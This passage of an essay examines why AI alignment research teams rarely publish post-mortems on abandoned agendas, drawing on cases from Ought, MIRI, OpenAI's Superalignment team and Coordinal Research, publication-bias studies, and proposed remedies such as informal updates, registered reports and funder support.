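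Ought had given part of the answer in August 2022, during a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum. When someone asked why its approach was better than working directly on alignment, Ought replied that in its early experiments, choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right way to split it up. When an experiment failed, the team could not tell whether it should have picked a simpler task or whether the method itself didn't work. The findings seemed to depend heavily on the choice of task and were unlikely to hold up in real use. Building a product gave Ought a better idea of which tasks mattered.

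This is a good explanation and would be useful to anyone planning similar experiments, but it is hard to find because it is in one bullet point of a reply about product strategy. It also answers only the first half of Dai's question. Ought explained why its experiments were hard to interpret, but not how much confidence in factored cognition the team had lost, if any.

Ought may not have thought it had abandoned anything. In the same session it called Elicit's design "an implementation of factored cognition", and it had released a software library and a tutorial for using factored cognition with language models. When someone asked whether anyone else was still working on the idea, it named interested researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind. On this view, the human experiments were an early stage of a continuing project, and Ought had no obligation to publish a post-mortem.

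But Elicit tested an easier claim. In one example from the session, the system would work out whether a medical study was double-blind by asking smaller questions, such as whether a given paragraph mentioned a placebo. If this works, it shows that splitting up a task can be useful when the pieces are simple and nobody is trying to deceive anyone. The 2019 game was about whether a judge with little information could catch a well-informed expert who was lying, and a successful literature tool doesn't settle that. Ought acknowledged the general problem that the features most useful to users sometimes taught it nothing new about alignment.

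Other people reached their own verdicts in the meantime. In 2022 one critic of factored cognition wrote that Ought had tested the idea and that the participants had "utterly failed". The critic relied mainly on one participant's memory of an exercise in which people took turns working on a programming problem for a few minutes each. The organisers of what appears to be the same exercise had reported that people solved some of the problems, though less efficiently than one person working alone, and that the experiment was only exploratory. Ought's much larger body of work from 2019 was at least as relevant, but Ought had never published an overall judgement of it that anyone could cite.

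## Why are such accounts rare, and what would make them easier to write?

The belief that post-mortems are rare is only an impression. The yearly shallow reviews, the natural source for a count, list inactive agendas but don't record whether anyone explained why the work stopped.

The impression that such accounts are rare is reasonable. In 2023 a compiler of *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in five years. If that is even roughly right, many agendas ended, merged or changed their names, and most of them probably left no explanation that a newcomer could find. However, explanations given in comments and question-and-answer sessions, such as Steinhardt's and Ought's, are easy to miss, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is based on only about two hours of work per entry.

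People in the field write about failed organisations and events. *Retrospective* (2023), by the founder of the alignment start-up AISafety.com, attributes the company's failure to rapid progress in language models and the usual difficulties of start-ups. In *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, an organiser describes a five-week programme that went wrong "largely due to fixable mistakes". So the field evidently tolerates admissions of failure. But unlike a start-up that closes, a research agenda often has no visible end and no founder who can tell the story.

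### What publication bias can explain

Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null or negative ones. Journals may reject null results, or researchers may never submit them. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) presents a way to tell these two causes apart.

The researchers studied a US programme that runs other researchers' survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. The programme reviews every proposal and requires an adequate sample, so a null result doesn't simply mean that the study was poor or too small. It also archives every study it runs, including those that never led to a paper. The researchers traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, and emailed a study's authors when they could find no sign of it.

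| Result | Authors wrote it up | It appeared in print | Share of written-up studies that appeared in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (most or all hypotheses supported) | about 95% | about 60% | about 63% |
| Null (most or all hypotheses not supported) | 35% | about 20% | about 57% |

Null results reached print far less often, but nearly all of the difference arose before submission. Once authors had written a paper, its chance of publication did not depend significantly on the result. (Authors may have written up only their most interesting null results, so the others might not have done as well.)

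Twenty-six researchers explained by email why they had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought the result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Nine had given it a lower priority and turned to other projects. The other two eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses with smaller, less representative samples.

Machine learning appears to have a similar problem. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve equations describing fluids. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and the other 12 mentioned both. It is harder to tell what happened to the negative results. Some researchers may have shelved them, and others may have presented them as successes by reporting selectively. *HARK Side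 of Deep Learning* (2019) notes that authors' reluctance is hard to separate from journals' preferences in machine learning.

AI safety researchers publish much of their work on forums, where no editor can reject a post. The prospect of rejection, the most common reason in the study, cited by fifteen researchers, should therefore matter less in AI safety. Lack of time, cited by nine, should matter just as much, because forums don't give a busy team any more time to write.

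The percentages don't apply to post-mortems, because a survey experiment produces one finding, whereas a post-mortem has to explain months or years of work and a decision that colleagues may dispute. The shallow reviews are a poor substitute for the survey programme's archive, because they cover only work that somebody has made public.

### Why AI safety teams stay silent

By the time an agenda ends, the people who know most about it usually have other work to do. Writing a post-mortem takes their time, while most of the benefit goes to other groups. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues argue in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) that leaving negative results unpublished is wasteful, because other groups then spend money and computing power on things somebody has already tried. They cite a game-theoretic model in which competing researchers prefer to publish negative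 results, provided the competition isn't winner-takes-all. Groups that share the aim of making AI safe should meet that condition more easily than companies racing for a patent, though they also compete for grants and staff.

Many results also fall below the standard for a paper. Karl and colleagues think negative results about established methods get a better reception than negative results about new ones. This may help explain why DeepMind's post was so widely discussed, since many other teams were using SAEs. A team whose idea was never used elsewhere has to explain the idea before it can explain the failure, and fewer people are interested in reading about it.

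Teams may also worry that funders and recruits will treat failure as a sign of incompetence, and an exchange during MIRI's appeal for donations in December 2025 shows why. A reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI wanted the flexibility to try unusual projects with a small chance of success, "without exhaustive justification (or post-hoc litigation) of each one". The employee added that donors who wanted a specific, known product should give MIRI less money.

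The reader then asked which projects had succeeded, which failures had been justifiable at the time, and what the record implied about the team's competence to do future work. The reader added that other organisations with changing projects had to answer such questions. The employee named the agent foundations work and MIRI's recent book as successes, and said that a research push in "2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee did not say how this push related to the undisclosed programme begun in 2017, so the two may not be the same.

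The employee also offered some lessons: projects need an owner with a clear vision, MIRI's estimates of its chances seem well calibrated, and smaller, clearer projects succeed more often. The employee apologised that this felt "sort of useless", and it was, mainly because readers could not check or apply the lessons. For instance, they could not judge whether MIRI's estimates were well calibrated without a list of the predictions and their outcomes.

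MIRI's position makes sense for donors who are happy to back a team's judgement, but it doesn't help researchers who want to know what the team tried. The reader's questions were a fair example of what a team can expect if it discloses a failure, since one was explicitly about competence. But a team can also lose support by staying silent. This reader then asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over organisations that did answer such questions.

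Sometimes nobody regards an agenda as permanently abandoned. OpenAI's Superalignment team had set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. After the team dissolved, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed only the team's name in its Graveyard. In the comments on that review, one reader objected that the leaders had left and that no new work towards the original goal seemed to be coming out of OpenAI. Another replied that relevant work was continuing at OpenAI and that the agenda was still being pursued elsewhere. If both were right, the people best placed to explain what happened had left, and those who remained had no failure to report.

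People can publish an account before a project has ended for good. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* listed Coordinal Research, a start-up building tools to automate safety research, as active but without public output that year. In 2026 its founder published a frank account of winding it down, including two splits with co-founders and a funder's refusal. The founder kept the company dormant in case they wanted to restart it.

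Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle at MIRI, which had kept most results internal by default since 2018. But the employee thought people exaggerated its importance, and said it wasn't why MIRI didn't publish complete lists of outputs and budgets. As a compromise for dangerous projects, the reader had suggested publishing the hours of work, the general type of project and whether it was still going. None of that would normally reveal a technical idea, and even the hours alone would help outsiders judge how much to infer from a failure.

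### What a participant can add

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) is a conversation about a small MIRI team that began work in September 2022, well after the 2017 programme had failed. Nate Soares mentored the team loosely, meeting with them for about four hours a day during one week in six. The team started with the "sharp left turn", Soares's idea that an AI's capabilities might suddenly generalise much further than its alignment. They later tried to understand idealised forms of goal-directed thinking.

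Kwa was disappointed with the results. The team would take up a problem, decide it was intractable or irrelevant, and drop it after a few days or months. Kwa thought they learned very little from the problems they dropped. They had too few concrete problems to work on, so they rarely got feedback on whether they were making progress. They were also inexperienced, and Kwa would have left earlier if an outside researcher had made their criticisms sooner.

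Caution about sharing made this worse. The team could share its own ideas but needed Soares's approval to pass on his. Because the project's purpose was to absorb his way of thinking, the members could hardly tell which ideas were theirs. Publishing any insight would have required a long conversation about where it came from, and Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing anything. After a year without impressive results, Kwa was less worried about sharing most of the ideas.

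Jeremy Gillen, who joined later, did not think that the project had been a waste of time or that the mentoring was largely to blame. Gillen had learned more in six months than in any other part of life, and found the secrecy rules basically reasonable. Gillen also found the complaint about concrete problems odd, because turning vague confusion into concrete problems was a large part of the skill they were trying to learn.

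Gillen also gave an example of what researchers can learn from an abandoned direction. The team wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its picture of the world without changing what its goal meant. They built one around a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. Peter Barnett, another member, noticed that this agent apparently couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing that led to the problem of how an agent can model its own future planning, which earlier MIRI research had addressed. The work produced nothing new to the field, but Gillen learned from it why that earlier research mattered.

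Barnett's view was somewhere between the two. He thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising, and that it didn't understand what Soares wanted until around June 2023, when it was too late.

The points they agreed on are probably the most reliable. Even Gillen called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, thought more research experience would have helped, and estimated that communication problems had slowed the work to about half speed. The team wrote this without Soares and asked for his response afterwards. Asking for it was fair to him and useful to readers, since only he knew what he had been trying to do.

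### What people have tried

Informal updates are one of the easier remedies because a team can write them while the work is still fresh. While Google DeepMind's interpretability team was still trying to scale SAEs to larger models, it published a collection of findings that did not meet its standard for a paper. These included a failed attempt to test SAEs on small artificial networks and a replication of an Anthropic training technique, which did worse than an existing method until the team modified it. The team asked readers to treat the collection like ideas from a colleague at a lab meeting. Such updates leave a record that makes a post-mortem much quicker to write, though they don't explain why an agenda ended.

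A team can commit itself in advance by submitting a registered report. Reviewers judge the study's question and methods before anyone runs it, and the journal publishes the paper whatever the result. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) credits the format with increasing the publication of null findings in psychology. Karl and colleagues report that preregistration has not caught on in machine learning despite a dedicated workshop, partly because the field moves fast and researchers need to be flexible. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* proposes something similar to registered reports but warns that good reviewers are scarce.

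For an agenda, a lighter version would be to write down a decision date and the results that would lead the team to stop. This might have helped Redwood, if Steinhardt was right that it should have reached its decision point months earlier. Setting such criteria is harder in theoretical work. When someone asked Gillen how to tell when to give up, Gillen's answer was mostly to see how exciting the research still seemed after arguing with people who disagreed. That may be the best anyone can do with a vague problem, but outsiders can't check it.

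Departing staff have written some of the most candid accounts, including Taylor's and Kwa's. They have less need to defend the organisation's plans, but they may not know the leaders' reasons, and confidentiality rules can still apply after they leave. Letting colleagues reply in the same document, as Kwa did, makes up for some of these limitations.

Funders could do more to encourage these accounts. Franco and colleagues suggested that funders penalise researchers who don't write up funded studies, though they did not test the idea. Coordinal's founder complained that AI safety nonprofits effectively depend on one big funder. If that is even partly true, a requirement from that funder would reach much of the field, but teams would also be reporting their failures to the organisation they most needed to impress. Paying for a few weeks of writing at the end of a grant seems safer than a penalty.

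Machine learning already has venues for negative results. Karl and colleagues list two workshops, including *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!*, and an online journal that had seen little activity in recent years. Another venue would help if it led people to start writing. It would help less with accounts of why an agenda was ended, which don't fit easily into a conference paper and which anyone can already post on a forum.

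The shallow reviews' compilers already contact people from most of the quiet or inactive agendas, so they could easily ask each one for a sentence about why the work stopped, or a link to a longer account. The answers would also provide the missing count. They wouldn't replace accounts by the teams themselves, since outsiders make mistakes. For example, a researcher at AE Studio complained that the 2025 edition had linked to AE Studio's real work under three titles that did not exist.

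### The case against a strict rule

Requiring a post-mortem for every abandoned project would take a lot of researchers' time. Kwa's team sometimes dropped an idea within days, and a proper account could have taken longer than the research. The case for writing one is much stronger when a team has publicly promoted an agenda, recruited people to it or spent years on it.

Compulsory accounts might also be less honest. Redwood's first post was too positive even though the team wrote it voluntarily. If a team could lose its next grant over a bad account, it would have a reason to blame bad luck, describe its original goal more modestly or present a failure as a planned change of direction.

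The most serious objection is that a post-mortem could put people off a workable idea. Readers may remember that an agenda failed and forget how little the failure proved. Kwa's team worked partly on symbolic AI, the older approach of building systems from explicit rules. Kwa had the impression that most such efforts had failed, but had no good idea why. An impression like that can discourage people from trying again without helping them do better if they try.

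Karl and colleagues expect publication to have the opposite effect, because other researchers can modify a failed idea and perhaps make it work. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how detailed the account is and how clearly it separates the idea from its execution. Withholding an account doesn't reliably protect an idea either. Ought never published a verdict on factored cognition, but at least one critic still declared it a failure.
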